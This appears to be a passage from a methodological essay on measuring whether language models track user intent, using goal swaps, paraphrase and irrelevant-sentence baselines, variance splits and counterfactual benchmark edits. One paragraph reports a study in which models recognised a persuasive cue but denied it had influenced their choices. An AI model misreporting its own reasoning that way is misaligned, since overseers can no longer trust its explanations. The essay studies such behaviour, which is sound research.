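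I am less convinced by another of Yang and colleagues' null results. DiscrimEval is a set of decisions, originally tested on Claude 2.0, in which a model answers yes or no about people of different ages, races and genders. In the larger Llama model, changing the person from White to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios, yet none of the 14 demographic changes differed significantly from a paraphrase. These tests compared the size of the changes and ignored their direction. If one edit raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest, the changes are equally large but the average shifts are 1 and 0. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression suits this benchmark less well because every profile is compared with a single reference. Still, a null result on size doesn't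 rule out a consistent shift in one direction, which is the effect a goal swap is meant to detect.

### Added sentences shift answers too

Testers often state the purpose in a separate sentence, so they also need to know how adding an irrelevant sentence affects the answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put strings of made-up words in front of exam questions. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks, but it fell by 4 to 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Gains on other questions offset these losses in the average. Even ten tokens of nonsense changed some answers.

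Adding a sentence that makes sense can have a larger effect. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked five open models to fill a gap with "she" or "he", as in "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." They then added a sentence before it, "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair." The technician's gender reveals nothing about the customer's, but all five models became more likely to choose "she" for the customer. In four of the five, unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" had smaller effects on average.

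Kumar and colleagues didn't test people, who might also be swayed. The models may also have mixed up the two people. When asked which one the gap referred to, they were right only 45% to 74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Some of the shift could therefore come from the models treating the technician's gender as the customer's. However, a further analysis found that 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, showed a dependence on context that simple repetition of the pronoun couldn't explain.

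An irrelevant sentence can shift answers in a consistent direction. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), models that answered yes-or-no questions about images usually said "yes" less often after irrelevant text, and the effect was generally larger when the prompt presented the text as possibly related to the image. A tester who predicted that a purpose sentence would produce more "no" answers might therefore get that result merely because text was added. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) offers a partial explanation of this interference. Certain attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words, give less direct support to the correct answer when they attend to an irrelevant statement.

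The irrelevant sentence used as a control for a goal swap should be about the errand. With an unrelated remark, such as one about the colour of the sky, testers would probably underestimate how much a model reacts to any plausible-looking detail.

The tester should also measure the shift in each direction. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models each moral choice without a cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with a matching cue favouring option B. The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating an unchanged prompt shifted them by only 1 to 2.5 points. On two of the three benchmarks, in about 40% of the cases where a model had seemed neutral, one cue moved it significantly more than the other. In a goal swap, a similar imbalance could mean that a model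 responds to one purpose and ignores the other.

### A goal swap with baselines

Suppose the fixed request is "The garage is 300 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The tester inserts one sentence between these two sentences. Every inserted sentence has eight words, and each purpose has two wordings. The table gives invented probabilities that two models answer "drive".

| Inserted sentence | Predicted answer | Model A | Model B |
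|---|---|---|---|
| None | No prediction | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "The owner repainted the front door last month." | Same as with no sentence | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "I'm getting my headlights adjusted there this afternoon." | Drive | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "The mechanic is realigning my lights this afternoon." | Drive | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| "I'm paying for last week's headlight adjustment there." | Walk | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| "I still owe the mechanic for my lights." | Walk | 0.16 | 0.42 |

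Several raters choose an action for each complete prompt and state what they think the user wants. The tester keeps the scenario only if nearly all of them agree with the predictions. The raters should also confirm that the detail about the front door makes no difference. CORE-100 likewise used human-validated pairs and included an irrelevant clause as a control.

Before running any model, the tester writes down the predicted direction for every scenario, the number of runs, the statistical test and the smallest effect that would count as a pass. Otherwise the tester may find a reason afterwards to call an unexpected answer sensible.

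Model B shows why the baselines matter. Adding the first headlight sentence raises its probability of "drive" from 0.20 to 0.55, but adding the sentence about the front door also raises it, to 0.45, so the first increase alone is not evidence of a strong response to the purpose. Averaged over the wordings, the probability is 0.49 when the car needs work and 0.44 when the user only has to pay, so selectivity is 0.05. Rewording the headlight sentence changes the probability by 0.12, more than twice as much.

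Model A's selectivity is 0.87 − 0.14 = 0.73, while rewording either purpose changes its answers by at most 0.06. Compared with the irrelevant sentence, the headlight purpose raises the probability of "drive" by 0.62 and the payment purpose lowers it by 0.11. The payment purpose has a smaller effect, but there was also less room for it, since the probability of "drive" was already only 0.25 with the irrelevant sentence.

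The tester needs many scenarios, because a hundred runs of the garage prompt only show how a model responds to that prompt. The paired test should treat each scenario as one observation and compare the change after a goal swap with the change after a rewording that alters about as many words. A separate test checks whether the average shift goes in the predicted direction.

If the model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can use the share of repeated runs that end in "drive", but these shares vary by chance. With 20 runs, a share near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so model B's selectivity of 0.05 could not be distinguished from chance in a single scenario. Zhang and colleagues estimate how large a difference chance produces by repeatedly drawing both groups of answers from runs of the unchanged prompt, then subtract that amount from the observed difference.

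Two further checks help. In the first, the user is having new wipers fitted instead of having the headlights adjusted, so the purpose changes but the answer should still be "drive". In the second, the request becomes "Am I having work done on my car?", and the answer should switch between the headlight and payment versions. Yang and colleagues ran a check similar to the second by swapping a patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?", which flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Without such a check, a tester who sees no change in the answers can't tell whether the model ignores the purpose or the procedure can't detect anything.

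### From a passed test to intent-tracking

Suppose a model does as well as model A across many scenarios. The conclusion that it tracks the user's purpose rests on five premises:

1. The answers changed in the predicted direction by more than repeated runs would explain.
2. They changed by more than they do after a harmless edit of the same size.
3. The model responded to the meaning of the purpose sentence, not to particular words in it.
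4. The model had not already learned the answers to these items.
5. The model worked out what the purpose required in this situation, and had not simply learned to pair that purpose with that response.

The repeated runs, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences support the first two premises. They can't establish the third, because a purpose sentence may contain words that suggest the answer. For example, "headlights" is associated with cars, and therefore with driving. Models also give a higher probability to words already in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant, according to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues discuss. A purpose sentence should therefore never contain "walk" or "drive", and suggestive words should appear under both purposes, as "headlight" and "lights" do in the table. A stricter variation keeps the suggestive words but reverses the meaning: "I'm not getting my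 headlights adjusted today, just paying." A model that relies on the word "headlights" will still recommend driving.

Familiar test items, such as the car wash question, cast doubt on the fourth premise. Researchers can address this by writing new scenarios after the model's training data ends, keeping them private, and comparing the model's scores on the new and public scenarios. If people find both sets equally easy, a much lower score on the new one would suggest that the model remembered the public scenarios.

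Learned pairings are harder to rule out because they also work on new items. A model may have learned that people drive to get repairs done and walk to pay bills, which would give the right answer for most errands of this kind. To check for this, the tester keeps the purpose and the request but changes the situation, for example by adding "The mechanic collected my car this morning." The headlights still need adjusting, but the user should now walk. A model that pairs repairs with driving will get this wrong. Here too, the tester needs an irrelevant sentence of equal length for comparison.

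A sceptic can always propose a more detailed pairing that covers the new case. Each unfamiliar combination of purpose and situation makes this explanation less plausible, because the model would need to have learned more pairings in advance. If the pairings gave the right answer for any purpose in any situation, the model would still count as intent-tracking, because the definition concerns what the model's actions depend on, not how it computes them.

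Tracking a user's goal does not by itself show that a model is motivated to serve it, since a swindler also has to keep track of what the victim wants.

### From a failed test to ignoring the purpose

A failed test requires equally careful interpretation. Suppose a model recommends walking to the garage whether the user wants the headlights adjusted or only has to pay. The conclusion that the model ignores the user's purpose rests on assumptions, any of which could be false.

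| Premise | What else could explain the failure | Variation that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| The two purposes call for different actions | Both actions are reasonable | Ask new raters, and let them answer "either" |
| The model noticed the purpose | It overlooked the sentence | Ask what the user wants |
| The model knew the relevant facts | It didn't know that the work requires the car | State that requirement without naming the answer |
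| The format let the model use what it knew | It had to answer before reasoning | Put the choice at the end of the reply |
| The model believed the stated purpose | It suspected a false claim, as with a request that could cause harm | Use an errand that nobody gains by lying about |
| The test could detect a response | The purpose had too little influence to change the choice | Measure probabilities, and make the distance less tempting |

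If the model recommends driving only when the garage is 5 kilometres away, the user 300 metres away still gets bad advice. But the failure would be in how the model weighs the purpose against the distance, and a developer would need a different remedy than for a model that didn't detect the purpose at all.

The baseline can also make a model appear to fail when it does track the goal. If some paraphrases of the headlight sentence accidentally suggest a different errand, paraphrasing will seem to have a large effect, and the effect of swapping the goal may not exceed it. Adding more scenarios doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the inflated baseline more precise.

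In Blandfort and colleagues' experiments, 17.7% of the significant effects on one benchmark and 10.5% on another were shifts away from the option the cue favoured. Most of their cues were attempts at persuasion, such as "It would make me really happy if you favored" one group, so some models may have been resisting pressure. Ordinary statements of purpose seem much less likely to backfire, given how rare reversed answers were in CORE-100. If a goal swap produces reversed answers, testers could state the same purpose both as a plain fact and as a plea. A reversal only with the plea would point to resistance, while a reversal with both would suggest the model had misunderstood what the purpose requires.

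Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute for these variations. When Blandfort and colleagues asked models about a sample of the choices that had backfired, in 78% of cases the models correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected them.

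## Measuring both kinds of change in one experiment

In the garage example, the tester compares how much a model's answers change after a goal swap with how much they change after a rewording. Kunievsky and Evans turned this comparison into a general method in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (ICML 2026). They vary what the user wants and how the user words it in the same experiment, then calculate how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from each.

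### Consistency and sensitivity

Let τ(p) be the intent behind prompt p, and let π(· | p) be the probabilities that a model assigns to all its possible answers. By Kunievsky and Evans' definition, the model understands users' intent if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts p₁ and p₂:

- *consistency*: if τ(p₁) = τ(p₂), then π(· | p₁) = π(· | p₂)
- *sensitivity*: if τ(p₁) ≠ τ(p₂), then π(· | p₁) ≠ π(· | p₂).

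The experiment needs to both change the goal behind a fixed request and reword the request behind a fixed goal. If it only reworded the request, a model that always gives the same response would look perfectly consistent despite ignoring the goal. A model that reacts to every change of wording would likewise seem to track the goal if the experiment never reworded the request.

No real model could meet the consistency condition exactly. When a user asks for the sum of 1 and 2, one phrasing might make "three" slightly more likely than "3", which breaks the condition although no user would mind. Kunievsky and Evans therefore add a relaxed version in which an evaluator decides which prompts share an intent and assigns a value V(a) to each answer a. If "three" and "3" have the same value, switching between them no longer breaks the condition. An even looser version lets the distributions of values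 differ by up to a distance ε when the intent is the same, and requires them to differ by more than ε when the intent is different.

The choice of V determines what the test measures. For the car wash question, the evaluator could assign 1 to every reply that recommends driving and 0 to every reply that recommends walking, so that differences in length and tone do not affect the value.

### Dividing up the variance

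The measure itself splits the variance of the answers' values into three parts. If v is the value of an answer, I the intent and p the prompt, then

- variance due to intent = Var_I( E[v | I] )
- variance due to wording = E_I[ Var_{p|I}( E[v | p] ) ]
- remainder = E[ Var(v | p) ].

E stands for an average. The intent part measures how far apart the average answers to different intents are, and the wording part does the same for different wordings of one intent. The remainder is the variation between repeated answers to an identical prompt. Dividing each part by the total variance gives intent sensitivity (IS), articulation sensitivity (AS) and model uncertainty (MU), which add up to 1.

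Suppose a model estimates how many minutes it takes to wash a car and how many to wax one. Each question has two wordings, and the model's repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 4.

| Question | Mean answer, wording 1 | Mean answer, wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Waxing | 20 | 24 | 22 |

The overall average is 17 minutes. The averages for washing and waxing each differ from it by 5 minutes, so the variance due to intent is 5² = 25. The average for each wording differs from the average for its question by 2 minutes, so the variance due to wording is 2² = 4. Adding the remainder of 4 gives a total variance of 33. Intent accounts for 25/33 (76%) of the total, wording for 4/33 (12%) and the remainder for 4/33 (12%).

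Kunievsky and Evans condense the shares into two indices. The *meaningful variability share* (MVS) compares intent with wording and leaves out the remainder:

MVS = IS / (IS + AS) = 25/29 ≈ 0.86.

The *intent comprehension index* (ICI) is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS, so it is high only if both are high:

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS) ≈ 0.81.

Because the three shares add up to 1, this simplifies to

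ICI = IS / (IS + AS + ½MU),

which for the example is 25 / (25 + 4 + 2) = 25/31. The index therefore penalises variation due to wording twice as heavily as random variation. That seems reasonable, since the remainder isn't always a fault. It includes the randomness with which models choose their words and any real uncertainty about the answer, and a request for a random joke ought to produce a lot of it.

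### An experiment with estimation questions

Kunievsky and Evans tested the method on questions that ask for rough estimates, because a question with one obvious answer would leave little variation to divide up. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 24 questions for each of five topics: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. (The paper's main text could be read as 24 questions in all, but only 24 per topic fits the number of answers.) Each question has a blank that can be filled in 12 ways, each representing a different intent. For example, one question asks how much energy an adult uses in an hour of an activity, and the blank is filled with walking, running, typing or another activity.

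To reword the questions, GPT-4.1 translated each one through two other languages and back into English. At least one of the two was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, whose distance from English makes the final wording more likely to change. GPT-4.1 then removed versions that no longer meant the same. From 500 paraphrases of each question, Kunievsky and Evans kept the ten that differed most from each other. This prevents near-duplicates from making a model look stable, but it probably also favours paraphrases whose meaning has drifted, since those differ more from the rest. Two people compared 200 paraphrases with the originals. One judged that 95% kept the intent, and the other 91%.

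Five models answered each version of each question 25 times, for a total of about 1.77 million answers. Three were Llama models from Meta with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two were Gemma models from Google with 12 and 27 billion.

Intent explained roughly 20% of the variance for the two small Llama models and roughly 50% for the three larger models. Wording also explained a higher share for the larger models. Size wasn't the only factor, because Gemma 12B did nearly as well on the combined index as Llama 70B. The estimate for wording is less certain than the one for intent. Averaged over the models, the wording share is about 16% in one of the paper's robustness checks and 27% in another, while the intent share is close to 39% in both.

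Kunievsky and Evans illustrate the possible patterns with single questions:

| Question | Intent | Wording | Remainder | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour at different times (Llama 3B) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Daily waiting time for buses, deliveries, doctors and so on (Llama 70B) | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Monthly hours a city department spends on various activities | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

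For the city department, some wordings of the question about event coordination led mostly to answers of around 40 hours a month, and others to answers above 100.

Testers could repeat the experiment with five answers per prompt instead of 25, since this reduction changed the average shares by less than one percentage point. They should check the generated questions first, because one is garbled and asks how many meals a household prepares "using weekdays".

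### Why the small models have the better ratio

The small Llama models scored higher than the larger models on MVS, but they aren't necessarily better at ignoring wording, because random noise doesn't lower that ratio. Suppose the variance within each prompt in the washing and waxing example were 400 instead of 4. MVS would still be 25/29, but intent would explain only 25/429 of the variance, or 6%, and a user could hardly tell from an answer which question the model was answering. ICI would fall from 0.81 to 0.11. Kunievsky and Evans make the same point about their small models, whose answers barely distinguished between intents, and they rely on ICI for the overall comparison.

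The finding that larger models are more sensitive to wording means that wording explains a larger share of the total variance in their answers. The small models had higher total variance, so the result doesn't show that rewording moves a larger model's estimates further. For example, if a small model's answers have a variance of 100 and wording accounts for 5% of it, the variance due to wording is 5. If a larger model's answers have a variance of 20 and wording accounts for 20% of it, the variance due to wording is only 4.

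### Changing a word is not changing a purpose

The main problem with using these results as evidence of intent tracking is that Kunievsky and Evans vary the intent in a way that also changes the literal request. They change a value in the text, such as "walking" to "running", or the income in a question about tax. A model that follows only the literal request will give a higher estimate for running and similar estimates for paraphrases, so it can score as well as a model that takes into account the user's reason for asking. The experiment never varies that reason, which for the running question might be to plan meals or settle a bet.

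The paper's definition of intent allows this. An intent is what the user wants the model to say, so two prompts share an intent if they call for the same distribution of answers. For example, asking for a 1 or a 0 depending on a coin flip has the same intent as asking for a 1 or a 0 depending on whether a random number is positive. This definition is easy to apply, but it excludes the purpose behind the request. A high score shows that a model responds more to a question's meaning than to its phrasing, as a combination of CheckList's directional and invariance tests would.

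A second experiment in the paper has the same limitation. The models approved or rejected loans and rated credit risks for 12 invented applicants, with ten wordings of the bank's instructions. Since categories have no variance, Kunievsky and Evans divided up the entropy H, a measure of how unpredictable the decision v is:

H(v) = I(intent; v) + I(wording; v | intent) + H(v | intent, wording).

The terms written with I measure how much knowing the applicant helps predict the decision, and how much knowing the wording as well adds to that. The Gemma models' decisions depended mostly on the applicant, while the small Llama models often gave different decisions on identical prompts. Llama 70B responded strongly to the applicant but also noticeably to the wording. A bank would want decisions to depend on the applicant, but the bank's purpose was the same throughout, so these results don't show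 whether the decisions would change with the purpose.

The shares also don't depend on whether the answers moved in the right direction. If the model had swapped its estimates for washing and waxing, every share would be the same. Kunievsky and Evans intend the measure to complement accuracy, and suggest that testers could use correctness as the value V. A high intent share would then be a bad sign, because it would mean that the model succeeds for one purpose and fails for the other. For example, a model that always answers "drive" is right about every car wash and wrong about every gift card, so intent would explain all the variance in its correctness.

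Finally, the intent share depends on how much the correct answers differ. If the mean answers for waxing were 12 and 16 minutes instead of 20 and 24, the variance due to intent would fall from 25 to 1 and its share from 76% to 11%, even if both sets of estimates were accurate. This matters little when comparing models on the same questions, but more when comparing topics. Social planning questions were more sensitive to wording than those about health and nutrition, transportation or personal finance, but this may partly reflect the questions GPT-4.1 happened to write.

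### Applying the split to a fixed request

The same calculation works for a real goal swap, such as the garage example, which has two purposes (headlights and payment) and two wordings of each. "Drive" counts as 1 and "walk" as 0.

If both purposes are equally common, the variance due to purpose is S²/4, where S is the selectivity. Squaring S removes its sign, so the shares can't distinguish a correct model from one that gets everything backwards. This table shows the split for the invented probabilities for models A and B.

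| Model | Selectivity | Purpose | Wording of the purpose | Remainder | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 53.3% | 0.3% | 46.4% | 0.69 |
| A with every answer reversed | −0.73 | 53.3% | 0.3% | 46.4% | 0.69 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 98.9% | 0.005 |

Model A usually gives the right answer, but its purpose share looks low because single yes-or-no choices vary a lot even when the model strongly favours one. A tester who can see the model's probabilities could use those as the values instead, which would remove the remainder and give purpose shares of 99.5% for model A and 24% for model B. Model B's 24% looks like a real response to the purpose, but it comes from a difference of only five percentage points. The tester should therefore report selectivity alongside the shares, for both its sign and its size.

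If a tester treated new wipers and a headlight adjustment as different intents, a model that correctly answered "drive" for both would fail the sensitivity condition. Grouping purposes by the action they require avoids this problem and fits Kunievsky and Evans' definition of intent.

The tester could also reword the request and combine every wording with every purpose. This would reveal whether a model's answer changes with the purpose when the user asks "Should I walk or drive?" but not when the user asks "Is it better to go on foot or by car?" Averaging over both wordings would hide this difference and make such a model look moderately sensitive to purpose.

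### Programming problems with harmless and reversing edits

Other researchers have combined the two kinds of change without dividing up the variance. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and edited the descriptions in three ways, up to ten times each. One edit deleted words, which they treated mostly as harmless noise. Another reversed or replaced a key word, for example changing "max" to "min", so that the original program would no longer be correct. The third replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical term. The table shows how often the models' programs passed the original problem's tests, over 11,853 attempts in total.

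| Edit | Function name visible | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Key word changed | 46% | 34% |
| Obscure term added | 56% | 46% |

Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models often can't tell noise from a change of task. With the function name visible, only 54% of the programs stopped passing when a key word changed. They also argue that hiding the name makes models reconsider the problem, because the name often reveals which well-known problem it is.

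The table only partly supports that. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of edit should pass much more often after deletions than after a changed key word. The difference in pass rates is 39 percentage points with the name visible and 31 with it hidden. Hiding the name made the models less likely to produce the original program after either kind of edit, but no better at telling the edits apart.

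The 54% is also hard to interpret, because a program can fail the original tests without solving the new problem. Between 8% and 15% of the problems were unsolved even before they were edited, so the changed word accounts for at most about 46 of the 54 points, and some of those may be ordinary mistakes. Ismailov and Asanova also acknowledge that some edited problems might still be compatible with the original tests, so a program could solve the new problem and still pass them. Writing new tests for each edited problem would show which programs solved it.

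The deletions aren't really harmless either. Ismailov and Asanova report that models still passed 85% of the time after losing 90% of the description, though they also describe deleting 10% of the remaining words at each step, which would leave about 35% after ten steps rather than 10%. With 90% of the description gone, the user hasn't stated the problem, and a good assistant might ask what it is. The experiment required code, so a model that asked would have failed. Passing may show that a model recognised a famous problem from its name and correctly guessed that the user wanted the usual solution.

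The obscure terms are the most interesting case for intent. In one problem, the program has to count the segments of a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. An edit changed "characters" to "phonemes", which are units of sound, but all six models still wrote the original program. Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt. However, a text has no non-space phonemes to count, and a programmer would probably assume that the client meant characters. A model that tracks intent might well do the same, and the experiment can't distinguish that sensible correction from the reuse of a memorised answer.

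### Changed facts in cancer cases

The Causal Sensitivity Score avoids some of these problems by specifying in advance how each answer should change. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, applied it to 224 cases from tumour boards, meetings where cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The task is always to recommend treatment, while one fact about the patient changes. For example, some drugs work only on tumours with high levels of a protein called HER2. If an edit changes the patient from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should stop recommending those drugs.

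A second language model compares the recommendations before and after the edit. It gives 1 point if they changed as specified, half a point if the tested model acknowledged the new fact but kept its recommendations, and 0 if nothing changed. Turk also scored how well the recommendations for the unedited cases matched the treatments experts had agreed on. The last column of the table shows the average without the edits to patients' surgical history, recalculated from the published results for each kind of edit.

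| Model | Agreement with experts | Causal Sensitivity Score | Score without surgery edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.66 |

Turk emphasises that the two scores rank the models in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.49. With only six models, that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The correlation also depends on the surgery edits, which make up 39% of the total, and is −0.03 without them. Still, agreement with experts is a poor guide to whether a model's advice responds to the patient. With or without those edits, Grok had the lowest agreement and the highest sensitivity, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest sensitivity.

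The surgery edits produced very low scores, from 0.04 for GPT-5.4 to 0.17 for Grok. Turk calls this a universal safety blind spot, but many of the edits were faulty. Three medical professionals reviewed 49 of them, and 29 were marked medically incoherent by at least one reviewer. Some added surgery meant to cure the cancer to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread, and leaving the advice unchanged may be right in those cases. Scores were no better overall on the 20 coherent cases, but there were only one to five of these per model.

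Coherent edits can also be incomplete. The records are typically about 80,000 characters long, and deleting the entry for an operation may leave later notes that call the patient "post-op". A doctor reading them would probably conclude that someone forgot to record the surgery. By contrast, the couch and lamp pairs in CORE-100 are short enough for raters to check that nothing else in the prompt contradicts the change.

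An extra experiment suggests that models also overlooked some changes. On 100 of the surgery edits, Turk had the models request the record one section at a time instead of receiving it all at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.27 and GPT-5 from 0.07 to 0.24, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05 even though it read mostly the same sections as the others. The new setup differed in several ways, so better attention to the changed fact may not fully explain the improvement.

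Specifying the direction prevents a model that gets every change backwards from scoring well. But Turk didn't include rewordings or other baseline edits, so the score doesn't show how often a model would have made the "correct" change anyway, for instance by happening to leave out a drug the second time. Adding harmless edits to the same records and scoring them by the same rules would make this a test of both kinds of change.

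### Combined tests of newer models

No published experiment appears to have tested a leading model by both changing the user's purpose behind a fixed request and rewording the prompts. The closest design is in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), in which five models read records of AI agents' actions and judged whether each agent had complied with a written policy. Rewording the policy should not change the verdict, but replacing a strict policy with a lenient one should often change it from "unsafe" to "safe".

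Weng and colleagues took more care over the rewording than most researchers do. Three people compared each rewritten policy with the original on six points, such as its exceptions and risk tolerance, and all three had to agree that nothing had changed. The team also ran each unchanged prompt three times to measure how often verdicts differed by chance, then subtracted that rate.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by rewording, minus chance | Verdicts changed by the lenient policy | Changes in the expected direction |
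|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | 59.0% | 118 of 118 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 61.5% | 122 of 123 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5% | 70.5% | 141 of 141 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 32.0% | 64 of 64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 35.0% | 70 of 70 |

Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that judges respond more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that the responses are comparable in strength and that judges can't tell the two apart. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the judge most affected by wording, the lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as cosmetic changes did. Cosmetic changes still matter to anyone who relies on the verdicts, since just moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond chance.

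GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the five models, did about as well as this test allows. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases after a harmless rewording. But its verdicts changed slightly less often after rewording than when the same prompt was repeated, so those changes probably happened by chance. They are still a problem for users, but they aren't evidence that the model responds to wording.

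A judge that follows instructions literally could pass this test too, because the wording of the strict and lenient policies differs ("must not" versus "should avoid", for example) and the judge only has to apply it. To test whether the judge tracks purpose, one could keep the policy fixed and change how the verdict will be used. A company that wants to shut down an agent automatically after a violation might need a different threshold from one that wants a list of cases for a person to review.

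In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording alone on strong general models. They divided the variance in whether a model answers correctly into a part due to the question and a part due to the form of the prompt, which included paraphrases, typos and stray characters. Form accounted for up to half of the variance for some models. They ran each prompt only once, so the share attributed to form also includes chance variation.

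Typos and similar errors caused most of the accuracy loss in the two commercial models. They lowered average accuracy across six benchmarks by up to 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, while paraphrases lowered it by at most 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. The part due to the question reflects only differences in difficulty between questions, not what users want.

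Free-form answers need a different kind of scoring. *SCORE* (2026) compared answers to questions about hazards after paraphrases and after changes to the type or location of the hazard. GPT-4o and a Gemini model were both stable under paraphrasing. Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's when the hazard changed, probably because they were more generic. Generic answers are a risk in goal swaps too, since advice such as "it depends on what you're carrying" fits almost any purpose without being very useful for any of them.

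*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scores how answers use personal attributes such as gender, with separate criteria for prompts where the attribute should affect the answer and prompts where it shouldn't. When the attribute should matter, an answer can score above the midpoint for using it only if the grader can name a specific claim or recommendation that improves on an answer that ignores the attribute. Repeating the attribute doesn't count. The same rule could help test whether models track a user's purpose. Under it, a reply that began "Since you're getting your car washed" and then recommended walking would earn no credit for mentioning the car wash.
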